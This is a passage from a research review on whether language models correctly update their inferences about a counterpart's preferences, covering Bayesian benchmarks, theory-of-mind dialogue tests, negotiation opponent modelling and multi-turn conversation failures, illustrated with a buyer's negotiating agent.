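This result is compatible with the one from the matrix games because the two tasks call for different amounts of updating. On the coin, the estimate should move less and less as flips accumulate. A first flip of heads should raise it from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth flip should change it by less than one percentage point. In the matrix games, each A should shift the log-odds by the same amount, regardless of the round. A model that simply followed the share of heads or As would therefore do well on the coin but update too little about the opponent.

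The measurements also differ. *BayesBench* scores how far the model's estimate is from the correct one after each flip, whereas the slope measures how much a belief moves in one round. A model that jumped to 95% after a few flips and then stayed there would be too extreme on the first measure and would be updating too little on the second.

The question in the coin task is also a problem, because if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for the next flip is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving its best single answer rather than its estimate of how often the coin lands heads. Samanta and colleagues connect the overshoot to earlier findings that training models as assistants makes them overconfident. That may be right, but the coin task cannot show whether a model is overconfident about the coin or just picking the likelier outcome.

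In a second task, much closer to inferring what a principal wants, the large models updated too little. Each model read 50 film ratings from one user and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, given each type's average rating for every film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with neutral labels so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of films. They scored each model's beliefs by their distance from the correct probabilities, where 0 is an exact match and 100 is no overlap. The average distance was 61 for the smallest Llama model and 45 for the largest. More ratings moved the larger models towards the right type, but they still gave it a lower probability than Bayes' rule does. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings and the models were given only the averages. Still, the same large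 models erred in different directions on different tasks, so a model's size evidently does not determine whether it updates too little or too much.

The buyer's agent might need to work out which term the supplier puts first, which is a choice between types, as with the film ratings. It might also need to estimate how much weight the supplier gives to delivery, which is a quantity, like the bias of a coin. An experiment that tested only one of these tasks could mislead readers about how the agent handles the other.

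*BayesBench* also tests whether a model can separate what someone says from how they tend to say it. A simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model has to judge how urgent the case is. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models put about 80% probability on the right reporting style, but they did not reliably correct for it. Several models judged urgency better when the prompt stated the style they had already inferred.

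The closest example of a persistent early impression in *BayesBench* comes from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The model receives the facts in instalments, and when the poster was at fault, the incriminating facts come mostly towards the end. Models that talked with a simulated poster rated the poster less likely to be at fault than models that read the same facts without a conversation. The difference was largest early on. It shrank for the larger models as the evidence came in, while the smaller ones tended to keep favouring the poster.

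The lean towards the poster did not come from anything in the early facts, so it is not an early inference that outlived its evidence. A model trained to be agreeable to its user would show the same pattern, and a negotiating agent's counterpart is not its user. The result does suggest that taking part in a conversation can change how a model weighs evidence. On the coin task too, small models gave visibly different estimates depending on whether the flips came one per turn or all in a single prompt, although the difference shrank as the models got larger.

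### Five rounds of flight recommendations

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant has to learn a user's flight preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail. The user has a fixed weight for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a flight's value is the weighted sum of its features, much like the formula for U in the supplier example. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which of them the user prefers.

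Inferring a preference is about as easy here as it can be. The user does not bluff, never changes their mind and always picks the flight they value most. If they choose a more expensive flight even once, they must care about something besides a low price.

Even so, Qiu and colleagues found that the performance of models without special training often levelled off after a single interaction. An earlier study of the task, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, found that the performance of Google's Gemma 2 models stayed constant as they received more information. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, the rate expected from picking at random among three flights. Its recommendations showed almost no benefit from the user's later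 choices.

A model that updates too little may never have drawn a conclusion about the particular user. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The resulting recommendations look the same as those based on a wrong early inference, but an agent that relies on a stereotype first needs to pay attention to the person's choices, whereas one that has drawn a wrong conclusion needs to revise it.

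Probing results support the second diagnosis, at least for this model. Tsvilodub and colleagues probed Gemma 2's internal state for beliefs about the user's weights and found essentially none, although they could read such beliefs in versions fine-tuned for the task. The larger models in the matrix games did represent their opponent's type. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and the version tested was small, so it should not be assumed that current commercial models fail in the same way. Still, the result warns experimenters that flat performance over several rounds can mean either that a model revises too little or that it never formed a view to revise.

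### Whether the architecture makes primacy unavoidable

A more ambitious argument is that primacy is built into language models. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. It uses a mechanism called attention to add information from other tokens to its representation of each one. Most language models apply a rule called causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model's representation of the supplier's opening message therefore stays fixed as later offers arrive, but it can influence how the model represents each of them.

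In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) try to prove that primacy bias is unavoidable in models where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. They define a token's "positional privilege" as the total attention it receives, summed over every layer and every position from its own onwards. If each position spreads its attention evenly, the first of five tokens receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, in each layer, while the fifth receives only 1/5. They conclude that earlier tokens always have more privilege than later ones, and they infer the bias from this.

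The step from even attention to all attention patterns fails because the proof counts only the attention an early token receives before a later one appears. Once both are visible, the model may attend more to the later one. In a sequence of three tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself. Suppose the second gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third gives 10% to the first, 80% to the second and 10% to itself. The first token then receives 1.2 in total and the second receives 1.7. The second token therefore has more privilege, even though the example obeys causal masking and the paper's other stated condition on attention.

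The main theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. Wu and colleagues count any change in the output when the input is reversed as primacy bias, so a model that gave too much weight to the latest offer would count as having it. They also assume that the output depends on position as well as content, so it is hardly surprising that some reordering changes the output. The theorem supports the conclusion that models of this kind will be sensitive to order for some inputs, but it doesn't establish the direction or size of the effect.

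The weaker claim has some support. The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models only partly pass tests of order-independence, because the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

A further theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging the model's answers over every possible order of the input. The number of orders grows very quickly, from 120 for the supplier's opening message and four offers to more than 3.6 million for ten items. A random sample of orders approximates the full average, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The theorem applies only to averaging, and training might make a model less sensitive to order without it.

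*Bias by Necessity* tested anchoring in twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models estimated quantities such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica after reading an irrelevant number in one of eight positions. The paper lists anchoring rates for six of them, ranging from 38% to 51%, and a curve in which the effect fades at later positions fit the results well. As with the $110 opening price, this anchoring need not involve a mistaken belief about the other side.

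The flight task is a more relevant test because its evidence concerns a preference. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds and looked at the recommendation in the fifth. Shuffling made no significant difference for two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, which agreed with the ideal assistant 84% and 69% of the time in the original order. Both models use causal masking, so causal masking does not always cause a large order effect, though the test may have missed small ones. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that order matters only slightly when frontier models weigh scientific evidence.

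An agent can still revise its view even when there is a real position effect. Suppose the buyer's agent gives the supplier's opening message one and a half times its proper weight, moving the odds for "price first" to 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the agent then gives the four offers their full weight, it ends at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. That is higher than the 20% the evidence warrants, but the agent now thinks that the supplier puts delivery first and can propose the right trade.

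A model can pass a test for order effects without ever revising its inferences, because a model that doesn't use the user's choices gives the same answer whatever order they come in. Gemma 2 without fine-tuning stayed near chance on the flight task in both the original and the shuffled order.

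## What dialogue tests show about tracking a changing mind

Tests based on conversation use a coarser measure than tests based on card games or lists of flights can, because nobody can calculate how far, for example, a remark about rising costs should move a belief. Researchers record what each speaker wants or believes at various points, ask a model about it and count the correct answers. They often call this "belief tracking", but the term covers at least four abilities, and a model can have some without the others.

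In the earlier case, another customer cancels halfway through the talks and the supplier starts to put price first. A buyer's agent that followed the exchange well could state the supplier's current priority, recall the earlier one, and identify when the priority changed. If the supplier's agent never mentioned the cancellation, the buyer's agent would have to infer the new priority from the offers. An agent that fails to revise an early inference gets the current priority wrong, often when nobody has stated it.

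Four studies cover different parts of this list. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (*NegotiationToM*, 2024) had models read negotiations between people. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, 2025) built a test called DynToM from stories told in linked scenes. Nguyen and colleagues built another, DToM-Track, from conversations in which a character changes their mind at a planned moment. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, 2025) gave models only one side's offers.

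| Study | Current state | Earlier state | When it changed | State nobody announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether and why it changed between scenes | Sometimes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for changes |
| Kuru and colleagues | Yes, but it never changes | No | No | Yes |

### Campsite negotiations, round by round

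NegotiationToM takes its conversations from an older collection in which two people play campsite neighbours dividing up packages of food, water and firewood. Each player has a private order of preference from the start. Graduate students read 395 of these negotiations and recorded, after each round, what the conversation so far revealed about each player's order and what each player would think the other's order was. They could also record that there was no information yet. The models then answered the same questions from the same text. Other questions were about the intention behind each remark, such as building rapport or finding out what the other player wants.

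One of the conversations closely resembles the supplier example. In the third round, a player says that they really need food and don't care much for water, but asks for all three packages of firewood and two of food. The annotators rank food first. In the next round, the player asks for all the firewood and only one package of food, and the annotators move firewood to the top. The player's private ranking of the items never changed during the talks, but their offers suggested a different top priority than their words did, so a careful reader had to revise the first inference.

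A model gets credit for an answer only if it puts all three items in the right order. The consistency score counts a conversation only if the model is right throughout. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step, gave the right order 63% of the time for what players wanted and 58% for what they thought the other player wanted. Its consistency scores were 17.7% and 14.2%. People scored 91% on individual answers and 75.4% on consistency.

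These results are now dated, but the consistency score should be interpreted carefully for any model. The conversations average six rounds. A model that got each round right 63% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get six in a row right only 6% of the time. Ordinary mistakes can therefore produce a very low score even if the model never clings to an old answer. To detect clinging, a researcher would have to find the rounds where the correct order changed and count how often the model repeated its previous answer.

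The errors also show a related problem: models tended to name an item when the conversation had not yet given enough information, instead of answering that there was no information. An agent that does this starts with an unsupported inference. The size of the problem is uncertain because how the questions were asked had a large effect. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right about what players wanted 63% of the time when one prompt combined the questions about all three places, 40% when it received the questions separately, and 20% when it had to give a ranking.

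Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their test makes the model a passive observer. *XToM* (2025) extends the campsite questions to other languages, but the model is still a passive observer. *PersuasiveToM* (2025) adds a check by asking about two people in the same dialogue, a persuader whose aim stays fixed and a listener who moves from refusal to being persuaded. A model that simply assumed people change their minds would do well on the listener and badly on the persuader.

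### Linked scenes and the changes between them

For DynToM, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 1,100 stories of five scenes each, and human reviewers discarded the implausible ones. Each story has a plan setting out what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in every scene, and what causes each change. In one example, John feels inferior in the first scene and respected in the second because someone has praised his expertise. Some of the 78,100 multiple-choice questions concern a single scene. The others ask whether something changed between two scenes, why it changed, or how it developed over the whole story.

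GPT-4o scored 64.0%, the highest of the ten models, while graduate students scored 77.7%. The gap is 13.7 percentage points, although the paper's conclusion gives it as 11%. It came from the questions about change. On single scenes, GPT-4o did slightly worse than people on beliefs (81% against 84%) and better on emotions, intentions and actions. On change, its scores ranged from 45% to 56%, while people's ranged from 74% to 79%. It could often identify what a character believed in each of two scenes and still go wrong when comparing them. Reasoning step by step lowered its overall score to 61.1%. Xiao and colleagues found that models reasoning this way often analysed each scene at length without comparing the two.

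Longer stories made the comparison harder. With seven scenes, GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly about the change from the first scene to the second, but only 26% about the change from the third to the fourth. When the researchers cut those stories off after the fourth scene, accuracy on the third-to-fourth change rose to 47%, so the later scenes had evidently made questions about earlier ones harder to answer.

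The 47% score is the better guide to an agent in the middle of a negotiation, because when the supplier's fourth offer arrives, it is the latest item in the history. The 26% score is closer to the case of an agent that has to reconstruct the course of the talks afterwards. The lower score is still relevant during the talks, though, because offers from the middle of a long exchange should count towards the agent's current belief.

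DynToM could also show how often a model gives an outdated answer by choosing a character's belief from an earlier scene, because the wrong options for a question about one scene include the character's beliefs in other scenes. The published accuracies don't separate this mistake from other errors.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) reports that Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 84.35% on 1,420 of the questions, above the human average from the original study. Wang and Tong were promoting their own system, which scored 96.48%, so they had no motive to overstate Gemini's score. However, the questions have been public since 2025 and may be in Gemini's training data. On questions about why a state had changed, Gemini scored only 43.75%. Negotiating agents need this kind of answer because the reason for a change helps them tell a real change of priority from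 a tactic.

### A test in which the latest belief wins

The results of DToM-Track suggest the opposite of a failure to revise. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write conversations between two characters with different private information, and planned the turn at which one character would change their mind. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a table and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. At turn 4, Alex learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The model under test reads the conversation and answers a multiple-choice question with four options, such as what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now, or when the belief changed.

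The test has 5,794 questions. Of these, 527 concern the belief after a change, 340 the belief before it, and 591 the moment of the change. Most of the rest ask what a character thought at a given turn, what they wrongly assumed, or what they thought the other character believed. Six models were tested, all small or fairly old by now.

| Model | Belief after the change | Belief before it | When it changed |
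|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% | 53.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 27.7% | 67.5% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so on average the models did barely better than chance on questions about the earlier belief. The two smallest models did much worse than chance, which is very unlikely to happen by luck over 340 questions, so something must have drawn them to a wrong answer. That was most likely the character's new belief, which is one of the options in the published example. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to recency and to interference from the updated belief.

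If models behaved this way in a negotiation, the buyer's agent would, if anything, be too quick to replace its first impression of the supplier. But the test leaves out most of what could make that impression persist.

The characters announce their changes of mind at the planned turn, either with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized" or by saying outright that they were mistaken. The researchers then discarded conversations in which a checking model could not find the planned changes. The template for asking about the current belief also mentions the update and the turn at which it happened, so a model that would never have noticed the change for itself can still answer correctly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases may help, and leave testing conversations with weaker cues to later work. In the supplier example, by contrast, the buyer's agent sees a price of $108,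 then $106, and has to realise that these prices are evidence about delivery.

The set phrases may also explain why models did so well at identifying when the belief changed, even though GPT-4o had done so poorly on changes in DynToM. A model can find the word "Actually" without comparing what the character believed before and after it.

The model is also an onlooker that reads a finished conversation and answers once, so it has no view from turn 3 to give up at turn 4. The buyer's agent has formed such a view, and has written messages and made offers based on it. An experimenter could measure the effect of recording an early guess by having some models answer only at the end, and others answer after turn 3 and again at the end with their first answer still in the history. If the second group gave the old belief more often at the end, the recorded guess would be the cause.

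An agent that poorly recalls the other party's earlier state may not know how far to trust what that party says now. Suppose the supplier's agent names delivery as its priority in the second week and price in the fifth. A buyer's agent that remembers only the latest claim has no reason to ask whether the factory's situation changed or one of the claims was a bluff.

### Preferences read from offers

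Kuru and colleagues used negotiations without dialogue, so the models had to infer preferences that nobody had stated. Four conventional negotiating programs bargained in pairs over five subjects, such as a car and a holiday, for up to 20 rounds. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the offers one side had made so far and estimated that side's weight for each issue and its score for each option (the *w* and *v* in the formula for U). The researchers ranked every possible deal by its estimated value and by its true value, then measured the correlation between the two rankings.

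The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, depending on the model and the subject. Language models can therefore infer a good deal about a preference from offers alone, but a simple counting rule did about as well. The rule raises an issue's weight whenever its value stays the same from one offer to the next, with smaller increases as the deadline approaches. It would raise the weight of delivery four times over the supplier's first five offers, and would never raise the weight of price.

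Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform such methods in most of the subjects. Their figures for ranking deals clearly support this only for the car, where no model did worse than the counting rule. The rule beat at least six of the eight models in three of the five subjects. Some models were better at estimating how much a deal was worth. For the car, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the rule.

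The study doesn't show whether accuracy grows with the number of offers. The models made a new estimate after every offer, and those estimates could answer this, but the published results are averages at the end of each negotiation. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, the agents' beliefs about each other did become more accurate as the talks went on. Accuracy passed roughly 0.7 by the midpoint, but only in agents that had received information about the other side's preferences.

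The prompt also gave the models a theory of bargaining, in which early offers reflect what a party really wants, later ones are concessions, and issues that change often matter less. The conventional programs tended to concede over time, as this theory assumes. A buyer's agent has to come up with such a theory itself or already know it from training. The advice about early offers might even mislead it. The supplier first asked for both the highest price and the latest date, so the agent can learn which matters more to the supplier only from the later concessions.

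### When the model takes part

A participant's own moves affect what evidence it receives. Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, criticise DynToM for keeping the model an observer. In their test, the model plays one of four characters and tries to steer another character's state of mind over five scenes. GPT-4o scored 48.9%, compared with 76.6% for people. But the test consists of multiple-choice questions about prewritten scenes, so the model's answers in one scene don't affect what happens in the next.

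Repeated games come closer to real participation because each move affects what the other player does next. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) distinguishes using information about an opponent from inferring it from the opponent's moves, a difference that a good score can hide. The evidence that models can use such information is stronger than the evidence that they can infer it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the probabilities of opponents' moves did better when given a description of the opponent. Without the description, its gains varied by opponent.

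*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's beliefs about its opponent by probing its reasoning in games where each player cooperates or defects. When the opponent always cooperated, the model sometimes misidentified it in the early rounds and cooperated when defecting would have earned a higher payoff. In this case the model did revise its early inference, later recognising the opponent and continuing to defect.

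It had more trouble with tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. In some games the model recognised it. In others, as mutual defections piled up, the model became more likely to conclude that the opponent always defects. This shift isn't justified under Bayes' rule. While the model keeps defecting, both kinds of opponent are certain to defect, so each further defection by the opponent has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model could tell them apart by cooperating once, because tit for tat would cooperate in the next round.

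A participant, unlike an onlooker, can run that experiment, and if it never does, it may mistake the results of its own behaviour for evidence about the other side. The buyer's agent could easily make this mistake if it offers more money for an earlier date and reads every refusal as a demand for still more. It will not learn how the supplier's agent responds to a low price with a late date until it proposes one.

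*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the full problem. A small model, Qwen3-8B, plays 50 rounds with a scripted partner that has set probabilities of cooperating and of carrying out its choice successfully. Some agents also keep a written profile of the partner. After each round, they rate the partner from 1 to 7 on traits such as trustworthiness and reliability and note their evidence, and the software adds the profile to the prompt for their next move.

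The profiles helped when the partner's traits stayed fixed. The researchers scored how well the agents judged whether the partner was cooperative, with 1 as a perfect score. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other, profiles raised the score from 0.43 to 0.73. With partners that behaved inconsistently, it rose from 0.02 to 0.49. Agents with profiles also chose better moves.

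In a further experiment, the partner's traits switched at round 25, and the agents could detect this only from its behaviour. They showed "inertia", and those that kept profiles adapted more slowly than those that did not. Because the model was taking part and was not told of the change, this is better evidence of a failure to revise than any of the onlooker tests. However, the game was simple, and the partner was scripted and had no principal.

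Part of the inertia may come from the agents' instructions to focus on the partner's dominant pattern of behaviour and not on isolated events. After 25 rounds of cooperation, defection could not become the dominant pattern until about the end of the game. The learner described earlier, which allows a 5% chance of a switch at every turn, would react far sooner. If the partner acts in character 85% of the time, this learner assigns a 99% probability that the partner is cooperative after a long run of cooperation. One defection lowers this to 73% and a second to 30%.

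Abdurahman and colleagues also report that, once an agent has gathered some initial evidence, it can save computation by using its profile of the partner without continuous updates. That is reasonable when the partner never changes, but an agent whose partner does change would keep acting on an early inference with no way to correct it.

Even with regular updates, the agent reads its earlier ratings before each move, which may slow its revisions as much as the instruction about dominant patterns does. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the instruction and deleting the old ratings before each round.

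## Building on one's own earlier guesses

In the matrix games, models updated too little even though the prompts contained none of their own guesses. A negotiating agent faces an added difficulty because it rereads its own earlier messages at every turn and may treat them as evidence.

Premature commitment means settling on a full answer or interpretation before having enough information. The buyer's agent would do this if it answered the supplier's first message by declaring price the factory's main concern and building a complete offer on that assumption. Contextual inertia is a model's tendency to stick to its earlier responses when new information should change them. An agent can have one problem without the other. It might commit early but revise its conclusion at the first contrary offer, or wait for several offers before reaching a conclusion and then keep it despite contrary evidence.

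Both differ from under-updating. Suppose the buyer's agent gives the supplier's four offers their full weight, but restates its guess in each of its own four messages and counts every restatement as 2 to 1 evidence for price. The restatements cancel out the offers, so the probability of "price first" stays at 80%. It would also stay at 80% for an agent that ignored the offers. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter could delete each agent's own messages from the history. The probability would then drop to 20% for the agent that had counted its own words and stay at 80% for the one that ignored the offers.

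### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary assistant tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the model first reads only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready. If it has already answered "three hours" when it learns about the melting, it has to correct that answer.

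"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. The study used 600 instructions and ran each one ten times for each model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o mini played the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Nobody told the models that more information would follow.

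The main experiment compared three conditions. A smaller experiment added two more conditions for two models on four of the tasks. The table gives the average scores from the smaller experiment, out of 100.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
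| Sharded | One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | One new piece per turn, along with all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The concatenated condition tests whether splitting and rewording the instructions made them harder. The changes had little effect, as scores across all 15 models were about 95% of those for the original instructions. The snowball condition tests whether models lose track of earlier pieces. Constantly reminding them of those pieces closed only 18% of the gap between the sharded and full conditions for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o mini, so forgetting can explain only part of the loss.

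The recap condition provides the most information about the effect of an agent's own words. Its last message contains every piece, just as the concatenated message does, but the earlier conversation is still above it. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that conversation in view than without it. The user's earlier messages add nothing new, so the model's own replies are the likely cause, although the recap condition alone cannot rule out that any long preamble would have lowered the score.

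The problem appears even in short conversations. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces each, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even with two. The problem disappeared, however, when the models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the earlier translations nearly intact, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. A guess about what a counterpart wants is more like the snowball problem, because one offer can change how an agent should interpret every earlier message.

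### How large the loss is

Laban and Hayashi report the loss as 39%, 35% and 25 points in different places. The 39% is the easiest to interpret. They divided each model's sharded score on each task by its full score, and the ratios averaged 61%, which is a 39% loss. Averaging ratios gives every task equal weight, however low its scores. For the smallest Llama model, a fall from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries counts for more than a fall from 82.9 to 45.5 on tool calls.

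The 35% appears in a figure caption without a calculation. It matches the drop in percentage points on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, where scores averaged 84% in the full condition and 49% in the sharded one, so it may be an absolute difference rather than a relative one. The 25 points are the difference between the averages given in the introduction, 90% and 65%, which would be a relative loss of 28%. Those averages are higher than the ones in the results table and closer to the scores of a strong model such as GPT-4.1, which fell from 94% to 63% on the same four tasks.

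The researchers also divide the loss into aptitude and unreliability. A model's aptitude is the 90th percentile of its ten scores on an instruction, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the sharded condition, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models can still do the tasks, but much less consistently.

Separating aptitude from unreliability makes the models look more capable than they were. On a task with right or wrong answers, a model that solves an instruction in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. So a model can lose little aptitude and still fail most of the time. A principal whose agent negotiates a contract once gets only one run, and should therefore care about the average. Reducing randomness does not solve the problem. With the randomness setting at zero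 for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with about 3 with full instructions.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and Hayashi propose premature answers as one cause. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, though, so the instructions may explain some of this difference. A vague opening might both invite an early guess and make the problem harder.

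Another proposed cause is that models rely on their earlier attempts. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer in the sharded condition than in the full one. We would expect this if a model kept patching its first draft instead of starting again. The equivalent in a negotiation would be an agent that keeps its original reading of the supplier by explaining away each offer that contradicts it ("they must be protecting their price in some other way").

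The models also made too little use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% to those from the second and third. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than those in the middle. An agent with this bias might give extra weight to both the opening message and the latest offer, so the bias wouldn't consistently favour the early inference.

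The last proposed cause is long replies. On the coding task, runs with the shortest replies scored 55 and those with the longest scored 43. The runs compared used the same model and the same instruction, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. But a model might also write more because it is already confused.

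### Whether newer models still get lost

The loss persists in more recent models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, and revealed the pieces in a logical order to remove confusion from shuffling. GPT-5.2 fell from 91% to 48.5%. (The 91% is the average of the four task scores; the paper gives 92.7%.) DeepSeek V3.2, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

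In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They found that the size of the loss depended heavily on the model and the task, and that models that did better with full instructions were not necessarily more robust in conversation. The effect is therefore still present, but the 39% figure is an average for 15 models from 2025 and earlier and should not be applied to a current model.

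Training can remove most of this loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) measured losses of at least 31% in five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They first trained each model to wait or ask when information was missing, then trained its final answers in conversation to match those it gave when it received all the information in one message. After this training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance on the maths task. Since each model was its own teacher in the second stage, it must already have had most of the ability to solve the problems.

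### Removing the model's own words

None of this shows that a model's earlier replies cause its later errors. Li and colleagues tested that directly. In finished conversations, they replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and left the user messages unchanged. The same model then wrote a new final answer.

Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. Shortening the history might have helped by itself, so in a smaller set of 264 conversations the researchers repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The gain in that set was 6.8 points with the padding and 6.9 without it, so the content of the model's replies evidently mattered more than their length.

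These gains are small compared with losses of 30 or 40 points. The test understates the harm that bad replies do, because it also deletes useful ones. A reply may contain a correct intermediate result, or a question needed to make sense of the user's next message. The average also includes conversations that had already succeeded, which could only get worse. Still, such a small average gain is hard to reconcile with the view that models fail mainly because they copy their own earlier replies.

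Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They collected failed conversations about problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once, and used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each failure. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to mistakes in the final turn. However, a transcript can show that the last answer resembles an earlier wrong one, but not whether the model would have answered correctly without the earlier one. Li and colleagues' replay addresses that question, so it deserves more weight, although the two studies used different models and conversations.

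Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the reply before it. In most conversations the resemblance was strong, and it was about as strong when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. This is worrying because a model should keep most of its earlier reasoning when that reasoning was sound, but revise more of it when it was mistaken.

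### The case that early guesses are reasonable

Liu and colleagues accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. They call early assumptions a "rational strategy" for a model trained to be helpful, because people usually prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. They attribute much of the problem to the simulated user, which reveals the next piece of information without objecting to the model's mistakes, so the model treats the lack of objection as approval.

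Bayes' rule shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose ordinary users object to a wrong assumption 80% of the time and never object to a correct one. A message without an objection then favours the assumption by 5 to 1, and two such messages favour it by 25 to 1. If a simulated user never objects, the lack of an objection provides no evidence, but the model cannot distinguish that user from an ordinary one.

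Liu and colleagues tested their view by adding a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the full instruction. The assistant then answers that request. Average scores rose from 53.6% to 73.9% for GPT-4o mini, from 48.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.8% to 81.9% for DeepSeek V3.2.

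The rewriting clarifies what the user wants, but it also removes the assistant's earlier replies. Under one of the published rules, the mediator must use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Either change would be expected to improve the results, so the test cannot separate their effects.

The recap condition separates the explanations better because it restates everything the user wants and leaves the old replies in place. If unclear intent were the whole problem, the recap should work as well as the concatenated list, but GPT-4o mini scored 66.5 with the recap and 84.4 with the list. The same model scored 73.9% with the mediator, which removed the replies, even though the mediator's rewriting can hardly have been more complete than a message that repeats every piece. This comparison is rough because the two experiments ordered the pieces differently. Unclear intent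 could also explain the recap's lower score if the user's earlier silence still looks like approval after a recap.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They write the probability of a response as a sum over everything the user might want:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

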